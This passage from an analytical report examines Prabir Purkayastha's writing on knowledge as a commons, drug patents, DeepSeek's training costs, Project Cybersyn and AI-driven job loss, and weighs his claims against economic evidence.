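# Prabir Purkayastha on AI, automation and the future of work

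## Who Purkayastha is and what he has written about AI

Prabir Purkayastha is an Indian engineer, science activist and journalist, best known as the founder and editor-in-chief of NewsClick, a left-wing news site based in Delhi. He writes about technology as a Marxist, mainly about who holds the rights to a technology and who gets the money it brings in. Artificial intelligence raises the same questions about machines that can write, program and answer customers' calls.

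Purkayastha has written little about AI, and less about AI and jobs. Only one of his signed articles, from February 2025, clearly centres on AI. So most of what passes for his view of AI and work comes from other people applying what he wrote about patents, chips and software. That is a fair way to read a theorist, as long as the reader keeps the distinction in mind. Other writers on the Indian left have written directly about AI and employment. Some of their claims would fit his outlook well, but he did not make them.

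### From power stations to NewsClick

Purkayastha worked as an engineer in the power, telecom and software industries, according to Monthly Review's short profile, *Prabir Purkayastha*. PEN International's *Prabir PURKAYASTHA* gives his birth year as 1952, but *Prabir Purkayastha*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), gives his age as 74 in late 2023, which would mean he was born in about 1949. By either date, he was in his twenties during the Emergency, the period from 1975 to 1977 when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. He spent a year of it in jail, according to Sharma (2026), *‘You Don’t Commit Yourself To Either Hope Or Despair’*.

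Purkayastha combined his engineering and his politics in *Enron Blowout* (2002), a book he wrote with the historian Vijay Prashad. It is about the American energy company whose power station at Dabhol, in western India, charged so much that the state electricity board stopped buying from it. The book's subtitle is *Corporate Capitalism and Theft of the Global Commons*, and he used the word "commons" again two decades later in the title of his main work on technology. In 2009 he founded NewsClick to cover progressive movements in India and abroad. He also contributes to *People's Democracy*, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), which has led state governments in Kerala, West Bengal and Tripura.

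Much of the news about Purkayastha since 2023 concerns his court cases. Delhi police arrested him on 3 October 2023 under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, India's anti-terror law, and alleged that NewsClick had taken a large amount of Chinese money to publish criticism of Indian policy. NewsClick said it "has not received any funding or instructions from China or Chinese entities", in a statement quoted in Newslaundry's *Delhi cops file chargesheet against NewsClick in UAPA case* (2024). The Supreme Court ruled the arrest invalid on 15 May 2024 because the police had not given him the grounds in writing, and he left jail on bail after 225 days. The ruling did not address the allegations. A Delhi court had accepted the charge sheet two weeks earlier, as OrissaPOST (2024) reported, and the case remains open. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court quashed a separate case about an American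 investment in NewsClick. The government has appealed, and the next hearing is on 14 December 2026, according to Prokerala's *SC issues notice to NewsClick, Prabir Purkayastha on ED plea against quashing* (2026).

### The two movements behind his view of technology

Purkayastha was a founding member of the Delhi Science Forum, which belongs to the people's science movement, a network of Indian voluntary groups that bring science to the public and argue over how governments and companies use it. Its best-known member, the Kerala Sasthra Sahithya Parishad, began in 1962 as a circle of writers who wanted science books in Malayalam, the language of Kerala. By the late 1970s its members were doing their own engineering calculations. When the state planned a hydroelectric dam in the Silent Valley forest, they published an assessment of the dam's costs and benefits and other ways to get the power,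 and the government eventually dropped the project. The premise of such work is that choosing a technology is a political decision, which citizens can examine if somebody explains the numbers to them.

Purkayastha's columns share the movement's trust in science and its suspicion of those who direct it. In a 2021 piece listed on The Leaflet's *Prabir Purkayastha*, he attacked the yoga teacher and businessman Ramdev for pushing his company's products with bogus claims. In a 2023 column that BreakThrough News carried, he wrote about India's worst train accident in twenty years and accused the government of putting vanity before safety. These columns suggest that he is more likely to object to the owners of AI than to the technology itself.

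The free software movement began in the United States in 1983, when the programmer Richard Stallman set out to write an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share. Software is "free" in this sense if it grants those four permissions, and it may still cost money. Copyright lets a program's author forbid copying. Stallman's licence uses the same right to permit copying, on condition that anyone who passes on a changed version passes on the same permissions with it. A company may build on the program and charge for its services, but it may not distribute an improved version without those permissions. Linux, the core of the operating system in every Android phone, carries a licence of this kind.

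Purkayastha has served as president of the Free Software Movement of India. For someone with his politics, free software is a useful working example of how thousands of programmers, many of them employed by rival companies, can build something complicated that none of those companies can keep for itself. It is harder to say how far the example applies to AI, because a programmer can change Linux on a laptop, while training a large AI model takes a data centre.

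### How much of his writing is about AI

Purkayastha sets out his ideas at greatest length in *Knowledge as Commons: Towards Inclusive Science and Technology* (Delhi: LeftWord, 2023), which argues for sharing knowledge instead of restricting access to it. His memoir, *Keeping Up the Good Fight*, appeared the same year. Otherwise he writes columns on a wide range of subjects.

Purkayastha's page at Globetrotter, a syndication service, has ten columns from November 2022 to November 2025. They cover the climate talks in Egypt, Australia's nuclear submarines, press freedom, a chip plant in India, the film about Robert Oppenheimer, the history of invention, Boeing's guilty plea over two crashes, Iran, renewable energy and the trade truce between the United States and China. None opens with AI or jobs. BreakThrough News lists seven columns from December 2022 to August 2023, two of which appear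 to be the same as Globetrotter's. The Leaflet, a legal news site, has eight from 2020 and 2021, mostly on vaccines, spyware and military affairs. Neither AI nor employment is the evident subject of any of these columns, which number about two dozen.

Several of his columns come close to the subject of AI, though. In July 2023 he wrote about Threads, the rival to Twitter that Meta had just launched. He observed that digital monopolies had until then kept largely to separate areas, and that two of them were now competing directly. Two weeks earlier he wrote about Micron, an American maker of memory chips that had agreed to set up a plant in India to assemble and test chips made elsewhere. He ranked this work as the lowest end of chip-making technology. In December 2020 he sided with Indian researchers against the journal publishers Elsevier and Wiley, who had gone to court to block websites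 that offer pirated papers. In each column he asks who controls something that others depend on, whether a network, a manufacturing process or an archive. One could ask the same question about an AI model, although his answers may not apply there.

Prison explains part of Purkayastha's silence on AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the public argument about AI and jobs took off during 2023. He was in jail from that October until the following May, and Globetrotter has nothing by him between September 2023 and July 2024. But he was free for the ten months before his arrest and has been free for the two and a half years since his release, and in that time he has mostly written about other things.

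The exception is his February 2025 article on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models had just unsettled American assumptions about who could build advanced AI. The article is about the contest to build the technology, not employment. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, some readers will connect the article with the police allegation about Chinese money. No court has found that allegation proved, and readers can check what he wrote about DeepSeek without settling it. His later appearances add little on AI. His three Globetrotter columns from 2025 are about Iran, energy and trade, and his June 2026 interview with Sharma covered courts, prison food and the death penalty.

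These counts are a minimum. Globetrotter's list omits the DeepSeek article, so it may well omit others. Nearly everything on the three lists is in English, although NewsClick also publishes in Hindi and Marathi, and speeches and video interviews are harder to find than columns. He has quite possibly spoken at length about AI and jobs in Hindi or Bengali. Until such a talk turns up, it is safest to assume that he has a developed theory of technology, which he has applied to AI once in print, but no worked-out position on how AI affects employment. This report therefore has to draw his remarks on machines and jobs from pieces about other subjects.

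### The terms of the argument

The vocabulary of this debate comes partly from economics and partly from Marx. A taxi ride is enough to explain most of it.

A *knowledge commons* is knowledge that people treat as a shared resource, open to anyone, because use does not wear it out. For example, a thousand drivers can follow the same street map without making it less useful, even though their traffic wears down the road.

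In economics, *rent* is what the owner of something others need, such as a patent or a platform, earns above the cost of supplying it. Suppose a taxi app takes 25 rupees of a 100-rupee fare, and running the app costs 5 rupees a ride, including a normal return on the money invested. The other 20 rupees are rent. The company can keep collecting them as long as drivers have nowhere else to find passengers.

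An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds, so that others can run and adapt it. Many of these developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. An open-weight model therefore often falls short of what the free software movement means by free.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or tasks to a machine or program, as when a driverless car replaces a taxi driver. *Deskilling* is the redesign of work so that it needs less skill, which makes workers cheaper and easier to replace. London's black-cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, but a newcomer with satellite navigation on a phone can now carry the same passengers. The job still exists, but experienced drivers have lost much of the advantage that kept their pay up.

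The *reserve army of labour* is Marx's name for the unemployed and underemployed, whose presence holds wages down. A driver who knows that forty others are waiting for an account on the app can hardly refuse a lower rate. Displacement adds people to the reserve army, and deskilling lets them compete for more jobs, so a machine can lower the pay of workers it doesn't replace.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If a country's whole economy were one taxi firm that earned 100 rupees after fuel and repairs and paid its drivers 70, the labour share would be 70%. If a new dispatch program then raised the firm's income to 150 rupees and the drivers' pay to 75, the drivers would be better off, but the labour share would fall to 50%.

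## Who owns knowledge and who collects the gains

Purkayastha argues that the extra income from a new technology goes mainly to whoever holds the legal rights to the knowledge behind it. He makes this case in his essay collection *Knowledge as Commons* (reissued by Monthly Review Press in 2024), using medicines, seeds, steam engines and software as examples.

### From shared knowledge to private rent

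Purkayastha starts by separating science from technology. "The objective of science is to know nature", he writes in a line quoted in The Wire's review, while technologists change nature by building artefacts. Engineers often have to build before the science is complete, and what they learn can lead scientists to re-examine their theories. He regards both kinds of knowledge as a common inheritance.

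Property law used to follow the same division. An inventor could patent an artefact but not a law of nature. The state granted the inventor a monopoly for a limited time, and in return the inventor published how the artefact worked. Before patents, craftsmen could keep a technique secret until they died, as Kevin Crane notes in his review for the British socialist site Counterfire.

Purkayastha describes how the bargain changed in an extract that NewsClick ran in September 2023 and MR Online reprinted as *Intellectual Property, Knowledge Monopoly, and the Rent Economy* (2023). In the twentieth century, corporate laboratories replaced lone inventors such as Edison and Bell, while universities and public institutes did most of the science. Later, discoveries in fields such as genetics began to turn into products almost at once, and universities began to run research as a business. The Bayh-Dole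 Act of 1980 let American universities patent government-funded research, and companies and investors bought the patents.

Purkayastha (2023) writes in another extract that "the people pay twice", first for the research and then for the expensive product. He cites a study that found that money from the US National Institutes of Health had contributed to research associated with all 210 new drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2016. Drug companies thus draw widely on public science, but the public's share of the total cost may still be modest, since much of the expense comes later, in clinical trials.

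Purkayastha considers patents worse than the fencing of village commons. Landowners could at least claim that fences protected the soil from overgrazing, but knowledge needs no such protection because anyone can copy it without end. A patent makes it artificially scarce by shutting out people who don't pay, and the owner's income from that scarcity is rent. In an earlier essay, *Knowledge and Science as Commons*, he calls a patent the right to "levy a private tax" on everyone who uses the invention.

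In the MR Online extract, Purkayastha writes that Apple gets roughly 31% of the profit on an iPhone, while Foxconn, which assembles the phones, gets less than 2%. He gives no source for these figures, and part of Apple's share is a return on engineering and software that Foxconn does not provide. Still, the example explains what he means by a rent economy, in which a company can leave the manufacturing to others and take most of the profit, as long as the manufacturers need its permission to make the product. He believes rich countries increasingly live off finance, patents and brands in this way.

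### The price of a cancer drug

Medicines are a good test of this argument because a patented drug and its copy contain the same active ingredient, so the ingredient cannot explain a large difference in price. In 2020 Purkayastha urged India to break the patent on remdesivir, a Covid drug, after the United States had bought nearly all the stock. In his ALAI article *The World Can Show How Pharma Monopolies Aren’t the Only Way*, he called for a compulsory licence, which a government issues to let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent, usually for a royalty. India had issued one in 2012 for Nexavar, a drug from the German company Bayer that slows kidney and liver cancer. As of August 2026, it had not issued another for a medicine, according to South First.

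Bayer charged 280,428 rupees for a month's treatment with Nexavar. Natco, an Indian maker of generic drugs, asked for permission to sell a copy for less than 10,000 rupees, and Bayer refused. On 9 March 2012, the Controller of Patents granted Natco a licence to sell a month's supply for 8,800 rupees, as Justice Sanklecha (2014) recounts in the Bombay High Court's judgment, *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India Through The Secretary*. BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar* gives the maximum price as 8,880 rupees, or $177, compared with $5,608 for Bayer's version.

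The gap between the two prices is 271,628 rupees, or 97% of what Bayer charged. The cost of making and selling the tablets explains almost none of it, because Natco's 8,800 rupees had to cover production, distributors' margins and a profit. Cipla, another Indian company, sold its own version for 30,000 rupees and later for 5,400, according to an interim ruling by the board that heard Bayer's appeal (Sridevan, 2012, *Order No. 223 of 2012*). Bayer offered to lower its price to an average of 30,000 rupees while Natco's application was pending.

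But the gap was not all rent, because Natco and Cipla had not paid to develop the drug. *Order No.45 of 2013*, the board's final decision, summarises a Bayer executive's testimony on development costs (Sridevan, 2013). He said that bringing a new drug to market costs more than two billion euros, that only one in 20 substances that reach trials with patients goes on sale, and that failures account for 75% of research spending. On those figures, a successful drug costs about 500 million euros to develop, and its sales also have to repay about 1.5 billion spent on failures.

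Nobody outside Bayer could work out how much of the price went towards such costs. The company put its spending at about one billion euros but said it could not break the sum down. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, disputed Bayer's claims in *Comments on the Bayer appeal of the compulsory license on Nexavar patents* (2013). According to Sanklecha, the US government also reimbursed half of the research spending because few Americans have these cancers. BioSpectrum reported worldwide sales of $934 million in 2010 and about $1 billion in 2011. Together, these came to between one and two billion euros, before the costs of making and marketing the drug. So whether Bayer had recovered its investment by 2012 depends a good deal on how many of its failed projects are counted as part of Nexavar's cost.

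India contributed very little either way. The Controller estimated that Bayer had supplied about 200 of 8,842 eligible patients in 2011. If all 200 had paid the full price for a year, they would have brought in about $13 million, little more than 1% of world sales. WBEZ's *Bayer CEO causes row over tiered drug costs* reports that Bayer's chief executive later said, "We did not develop this product for the Indian market". Bayer's price put the drug beyond the reach of most Indian patients and raised very little for research, which is strong evidence for Purkayastha's complaint about access.

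Under Indian law, the test was whether the public could reasonably afford the patented invention. The appeal board held that Bayer's research costs had no bearing on that, so it did not need to decide how much of the price was rent. It upheld the licence and raised Natco's royalty from 6% to 7% of sales. Bayer lost its last appeal in December 2014 (Medical Xpress, 2014).

### What this implies for AI

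Purkayastha does not apply this argument to AI in these writings, so doing so is an inference. AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of text and code, much of which people put online for anyone to read. The companies keep many of their best models on their own servers and charge for access. In Purkayastha's terms, they have drawn on a commons and fenced off what they made from it. A programmer who spent years answering strangers' questions on a forum may now pay a monthly fee for a model trained on those answers.

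A closed AI model is in one respect a worse bargain for the public than a patent. A patent holder has to publish the invention and loses the exclusive right to it after 20 years, while the owner of a closed model can keep it secret indefinitely. But a model's scarcity is less artificial than a patented formula's. Reusing a chemical formula costs nothing, whereas every answer from a model takes computing time and electricity. Part of a subscription pays for that and for training, so not all of it is rent.

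Many writers want AI companies to pay for using their books. Purkayastha might not take their side, because he regards copyright as a temporary monopoly too. In *Knowledge and Science as Commons* he asks whether society should enforce it when copying costs almost nothing, and how writers would earn a living if it didn't. A rule like the one in Stallman's free software licence would be closer to his outlook. Under such a rule, companies that train AI on shared material would have to publish their models, as DeepSeek has done with some of its own, and perhaps the training data.

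Even the owner of a closed model may not keep the gains from it. Suppose a model saves a translation agency 100 rupees on each document. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge nearly 100 rupees. If ten companies sell equally good ones, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model, say 10 rupees, and the agency will keep the other 90. If the agencies also compete hard, most of the 90 will go to their customers in lower prices. The translators get a share only if they can bargain for one, or if cheaper translation brings in enough new work to raise their pay. Purkayastha's theory of rent describes the first case well, but it applies less to the others, in which the model's owner earns little and the translators may still lose.

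### Who would pay for the research?

Defenders of patents argue that companies would not pay for research if rivals could copy the results immediately. Purkayastha replies that the state can reward inventors without granting a monopoly, either by offering prizes or by letting anyone use an invention in return for a royalty.

He also doubts that monopolies speed up invention. His main historical case is James Watt, whose steam-engine patent of 1769 lasted until 1800 because Parliament extended it. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent, and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades afterwards. Watt had sued mine engineers in Cornwall when they tried to improve on his design, and they later published their advances in a shared journal. Between 1810 and 1835 the fuel efficiency of steam engines rose about fivefold. The timing fits Purkayastha's argument,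 but demand for engines was also rising as Britain industrialised, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the patent had held back.

Purkayastha's case is weaker for medicines. He cites research by the economists James Bessen and Michael Meurer, who found that patents cost more in litigation than they earn in revenue, but they made an exception for pharmaceuticals. A royalty on the Indian scale would not have paid for Nexavar's development. Natco's 7% royalty came to at most 616 rupees, or about $12, per patient each month. At that rate, more than four million people would have had to take the drug for a year to repay even 500 million euros.

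Somebody else has to pay, then, either patients in richer countries or taxpayers, and Purkayastha prefers taxpayers. He proposes that a publicly funded body oversee a drug's development from the first promising compound to official approval, and then let anyone make it. He says partnerships working on diseases of the poor have brought the cost of finding a drug below $50 million, against the $500 million that companies claim. That is encouraging, but it relies on a 2006 estimate and is far below Bayer's figure of two billion euros.

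The objection is even stronger for AI. Purkayastha complains that with drugs, the state carries the risk and private capital takes the reward. Publicly funded scientists did much of the early research on AI, but private companies and their investors pay to train most of the largest models, and they will lose that money if too few customers pay to use the models.

### Competition and the critics on the left

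Competition can also pass the gains to users. When Cipla cut its price from 30,000 rupees to 5,400, patients benefited. Competition among Indian manufacturers had earlier lowered the price of HIV drugs by nearly 99%, according to *Groundbreaking move sets precedent for overcoming drug price barriers*, a statement from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Purkayastha could fairly answer that these manufacturers were able to compete because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. But AI companies already compete without any government setting a patent aside. By his own reasoning, rent should then go to the parts of the industry with the fewest competitors, which may be chips or data centres.

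Non-Marxists can share this concern. Georgetown Law's *Intellectual Property* makes a similar case in free-market terms, arguing that a few technology and drug companies hold so many patents that new rivals struggle to enter the market.

Reviewers on the left have been divided about the book. The economist Venkatesh Athreya, writing in Frontline, found its case against strong patents convincing. Crane liked many of the essays but thought the collection was less focused than its title promised, with too much detail on subjects such as Indian telecoms. The theory of ownership takes up only part of the book, so readers who want to apply it to AI have to make many of the connections themselves.

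Renato Flores goes further in *The Dilemmas of the Scientific Left*, a review for the magazine Science for the People. He thinks Purkayastha idealises the decades after the Second World War, when governments paid for science and, supposedly, everyone shared it. He also objects to Purkayastha's claim that social choices affect a machine's appearance more than its basic function, and points to computers built for mass surveillance as evidence against it. His point also applies to AI at work. A company can design a system to help call-centre staff find answers, or to time their pauses and mark them down. Making the monitoring software free would not turn it into a tool for helping staff.

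Flores's sharpest criticism is that Purkayastha's remedy says little about how citizens might run science more democratically. He writes that Purkayastha ends up close to the policy of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, under which the state protects Indian companies until they can compete abroad. That policy could bring more of the rent to India, but it would not by itself give workers or customers a larger share. An Indian company with a closed AI model could charge a Delhi translation agency as much as an American company does.

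## Who can build and control AI

In early 2025, many people in the AI industry thought that only a few rich American companies could afford to train the best models. DeepSeek then released models that seemed to match theirs at a fraction of the cost. In *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths*, Purkayastha (2025) welcomed this as evidence that smaller companies and poorer countries could compete.

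### His account of DeepSeek

Purkayastha writes that DeepSeek spent two months and under $6 million on a model comparable to OpenAI's, and puts its costs at 3 to 5% of what the American companies had spent. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia had weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. Purkayastha attributes DeepSeek's success to "clever engineering" and doesn't credit it with any new mathematics. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had run investment funds that traded using mathematical models, and he moved some of his money and staff into AI. The company also published its models' weights and two detailed technical reports.

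He uses this to attack two sceptics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a visit to India that it was "totally hopeless" for a small team with little money to try to match the big American companies. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, advised India to build products on other people's foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, rather than train its own. Purkayastha thought this advice meant "ceding the tech baton completely to the US".

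Purkayastha concludes that Nvidia's share price was due for a major correction, that many more companies would enter the race, and that technology sanctions don't work. He recalls the room-sized IBM machines that came before the personal computer, and asks whether the industry still needed the huge data centres it was planning. If it didn't, he adds, the United States would burn less natural gas to power them.

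### Where the six million dollars comes from

The cost figure is for DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Training it took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the same totals and gives the number of chips as 2,048. Each chip therefore ran for about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, which is consistent with Purkayastha's figure of two months.

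This sum covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. It also excludes salaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, about 24 times as many as it used for the final run. At $2 an hour each, renting that many for a year would cost $876 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, so only part of that cost would be for AI. Still, a newcomer with $6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did. The $6 million also did not pay for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, although Purkayastha says the real advance was in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

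His figure of 3 to 5% also looks too low for the training run alone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips. V3 needed about 9% as many hours. That makes DeepSeek about 11 times as efficient as Meta, not the 45 to 50 times that Purkayastha quotes from the technology writer Jeffrey Emanuel.

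Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, so each step of training takes much less computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied existing formulas to V3's size and design and estimated that training took about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the real figure. This supports Purkayastha's description of DeepSeek's work as engineering. It also means richer companies could use the same methods on far more chips.

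### His forecasts after 22 months

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value in one day in January 2025 (the article says "million", evidently a slip). But anyone who sold on Purkayastha's forecast would have missed a large gain. By October 2026 its shares were at a record high and it was worth almost $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Its value had fallen to about $3 trillion by 20 November, eight days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned. The board then reinstated him, and the value rose to about $4 trillion in a day, according to Hong (2026), *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Cheap Chinese models had little to do with that episode. Investors still doubt that spending on AI infrastructure will pay off, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets,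 raises governance concerns* (2026). A lasting correction may therefore still come, but for a different reason from the one Purkayastha gave.

Companies also went ahead with the data centres. Goswami (2026) reports in *The AI Investment Cycle* that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled to $318 billion in 2025, and cites a projection that the five largest cloud companies would invest $602 billion in 2026, about three-quarters of it for AI. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. AI companies have bought so much memory that it has become scarce, and Android Authority reported in December that the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026.

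Purkayastha wrongly assumed that more efficient models would reduce the demand for computing. If the cost of an answer falls by 90% and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total spending doubles. Training is also only part of the demand. Goswami cites a forecast that running models for users would take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

Purkayastha had better grounds for doubting that computing power alone explained progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That many operations is about 35 times the estimate for V3 and, at V3's cost per operation, would cost less than $200 million, far less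 than the industry spends on data centres. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them.

The forecast that more companies would enter has held up best. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists large models from the Chinese companies Baidu and MiniMax and from public institutions in Switzerland. Goswami finds that open-weight models now perform almost as well as the leading closed ones at a fraction of the training cost. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind, but they may be good enough for a hospital or a bank. American companies with enormous budgets still make the very best models, so smaller companies have entered the field but have not yet taken the lead.

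Purkayastha had made up his mind about sanctions long before DeepSeek. NewsClick lists an earlier column of his titled *Tech Denial Regimes Won't Work Against India or China*. DeepSeek is weaker evidence that sanctions fail than he suggests. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800 chips before the United States banned their export in 2023, so V3 depended on a gap in the sanctions. The H800 was also less limited than he implies. It computes as fast as the chip it replaced, and only its connections to other chips are slower. Liang said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

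The controls still matter in late 2026. Nvidia's forecast for its current quarter assumes no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Congress is investigating whether advanced Nvidia chips reached China anyway (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). If they did, the sanctions are being evaded, but Chinese companies also still want American chips. The sanctions have clearly not stopped China from building advanced AI, but they may well have slowed it down, a possibility Purkayastha doesn't consider.

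### Should India build its own models?

The main argument for Nilekani's advice is cost. Developers in Singapore have adapted American open-weight models to the languages of Southeast Asia. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that one of the smaller models took 1,350 GPU hours, or $2,700 at $2 an hour. A version with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 hours, or roughly $152,000. India could do the same for dozens of languages for less than the cost of V3's final run. Goswami, who works at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, similarly wants the government to pay for adapting open models and for the computers to run them, and to leave building the most advanced models to others.

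Purkayastha worries that a country that only uses technology forgets how to make it. His example is the state-owned Semiconductor Complex at Mohali, in northern India, which he says had come within one or two generations of the world's best chips when it burned down in 1989. The government never rebuilt it, he writes, and India now offers foreign companies large incentives to package chips in the country. The risk of losing such skills is a good reason for India to train some AI models itself, even if foreign ones are cheaper, because engineers learn by building. But he doesn't say how much India should spend on this, or which hospitals or schools should have their funding delayed as a result.

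DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights supports both sides of this dispute. It suggests that a capable Indian team might build a good model, but it also makes building one less urgent. An Indian company that has downloaded the weights can adapt the model without asking anyone, and nobody in Beijing or California can switch it off.

That independence has limits. People can't reproduce DeepSeek's models without the training data, which the company didn't publish, though Purkayastha says the models can be reproduced. DeepSeek also chose the MIT licence, which is more permissive than Stallman's and lets anyone sell an improved version of the model as a closed product.

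At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory, so Purkayastha's comparison with the personal computer doesn't work for a model of this size. Running it takes a server with several powerful chips, and Nvidia dominates the market for them. After the direct cost of its products, Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales. Part of that pays for research, but a margin this large is what his theory of rent would predict for a company with few serious rivals. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, so a developer in Chennai may soon download a free Chinese model from a site Nvidia owns and run it on Nvidia chips.

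### Project Cybersyn and the role of workers

Purkayastha's praise for DeepSeek is surprising for a Marxist, because a hedge fund owns the company. He comes closer to describing public control of computing in a September 2023 essay on Chile, which Peoples Dispatch carried. The essay is about Project Cybersyn, a computer system that Salvador Allende's socialist government began building in 1971 to help run the factories it had nationalised. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed it. Factories sent their production figures to Santiago by telex, a network of machines for typed messages, and a computer there checked them for signs of trouble so that managers could act before a shortage spread. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

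Purkayastha is most interested in self-reliance. He praises Allende's government for planning a semiconductor plant, and argues that a poor country escapes dependence by creating new knowledge, not just by making at home what it used to import. He also asks who owns the means of production, which he says include "the infrastructure producing knowledge". Data centres and AI models would fit that description, though he doesn't mention them.

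The essay mentions workers only once, as a source of "direct feedback" from the factory floor. Such feedback helps the planners, but it doesn't give workers a say in whether the factory replaces them with machines.

Other accounts give Chile's workers a larger role. According to New Socialist, Beer and Allende wanted Cybersyn to decentralise the economy and allow worker control. ZNetwork recounts that when truck owners and drivers tried to bring the country to a halt in 1972, workers who supported the government used the telex network to pass on information from the shop floor. Morozov (2023), in *Cybersyn has much to teach us today*, sees a path to democratic technology in Allende's legacy, and Purkayastha draws heavily on his podcast about the project. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is much more critical, calling the project "a masterful branding effort". The article begins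 with a 1971 strike at the Yarur textile mill, which pushed the government further than it had planned to go. The strikers, who had no computer network, arguably had more influence over Chilean industry than the workers who later sent figures to Cybersyn.

An AI model can be open, Indian and publicly owned and still put people out of work. A state-owned bank could download an open-weight model, run it in Mumbai and close its call centre. Openness may even speed up job losses. The translation agency in the earlier example has little reason to replace its translators while a monopolist takes nearly all the savings, but it has a strong reason once it can run an open model and keep most of the savings itself.

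Purkayastha doesn't answer this objection in either piece. The DeepSeek article doesn't mention workers. In the Cybersyn essay he calls it naive to have believed that free software and the internet would bring about socialism by themselves, so he would probably agree that publishing a model's weights is not enough. He might add that a publicly owned bank could use the savings to shorten its employees' hours, while a private one would pay them out to shareholders. But a finance ministry short of money could just as easily order the bank to cut staff. To prevent that, the employees would need power to bargain over how the bank uses the model, and he doesn't discuss how they would get it.

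## Job loss, deskilling and the comparison with earlier machines

Purkayastha had written about AI before the DeepSeek article. His April 2016 column, *Will Machines Replace Human Beings?*, discussed what intelligent machines would do to jobs. It appeared a month after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Purkayastha (2016) put service workers "in the same position that the weavers were in before the industrial revolution". Much of the short column explains Go, but it is his most direct statement on AI and work.

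His argument follows Marx. Before the Industrial Revolution, five spinners were needed to supply one weaver with yarn. Factory owners broke the spinner's work into separate movements and then built machines to perform them. Steam supplied the power, but the spinners lost their living because the machines had taken over their skill. Purkayastha thought programmers were now doing the same to mental work, by breaking down how people think through a task and copying the steps. Whether an employer then replaces the worker depends on whether the machine costs less.

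Purkayastha was right that machines would move into services and mental work, but wrong about which jobs would go first. He wrote that McDonald's workers, multiplex ticket sellers and drivers could all "conceivably" lose their jobs to machines within a decade, a period that ended in April 2026. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but most taxis still have a driver, and McDonald's still has people in its kitchens. He also accepted that a machine could not hold "a halfway decent conversation", but within seven years machines could. As a result, AI reached translators, programmers and call-centre staff before it reached the workers he had listed.

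His remedy was socialism. He believed that under capitalism any advance in technology works against people, and that a "gentler, kinder" version of the system would not change this. Two weeks earlier, the same weekly had answered a reader in Kolkata who asked where Marxists stand on automation. The reply, People's Democracy's *Thinking Together* (2016), closely resembles Purkayastha's column but is unsigned. It explains that the effect of better tools depends on who owns them. A weaver who owned his loom gained from a better one, while a mill worker could lose his job to it. The columnist also granted that mechanisation had eventually led to an enormous expansion of employment in other industries, and most of the argument about AI and jobs is over whether that will happen again.

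### Patnaik's hundred workers

*AI and Employment*, published by the economist Prabhat Patnaik in *People's Democracy* in June 2024, makes the fullest case about AI and jobs in Purkayastha's political circle. Patnaik imagines a technology that lets 50 workers produce what used to take 100. In a society that shares both work and output, everyone could work half the hours for the same pay, or work as long as before and have twice as much. A capitalist employer would dismiss 50 of the 100. The dismissed workers would join the reserve army of labour, and those still employed would find it harder to ask for a rise.

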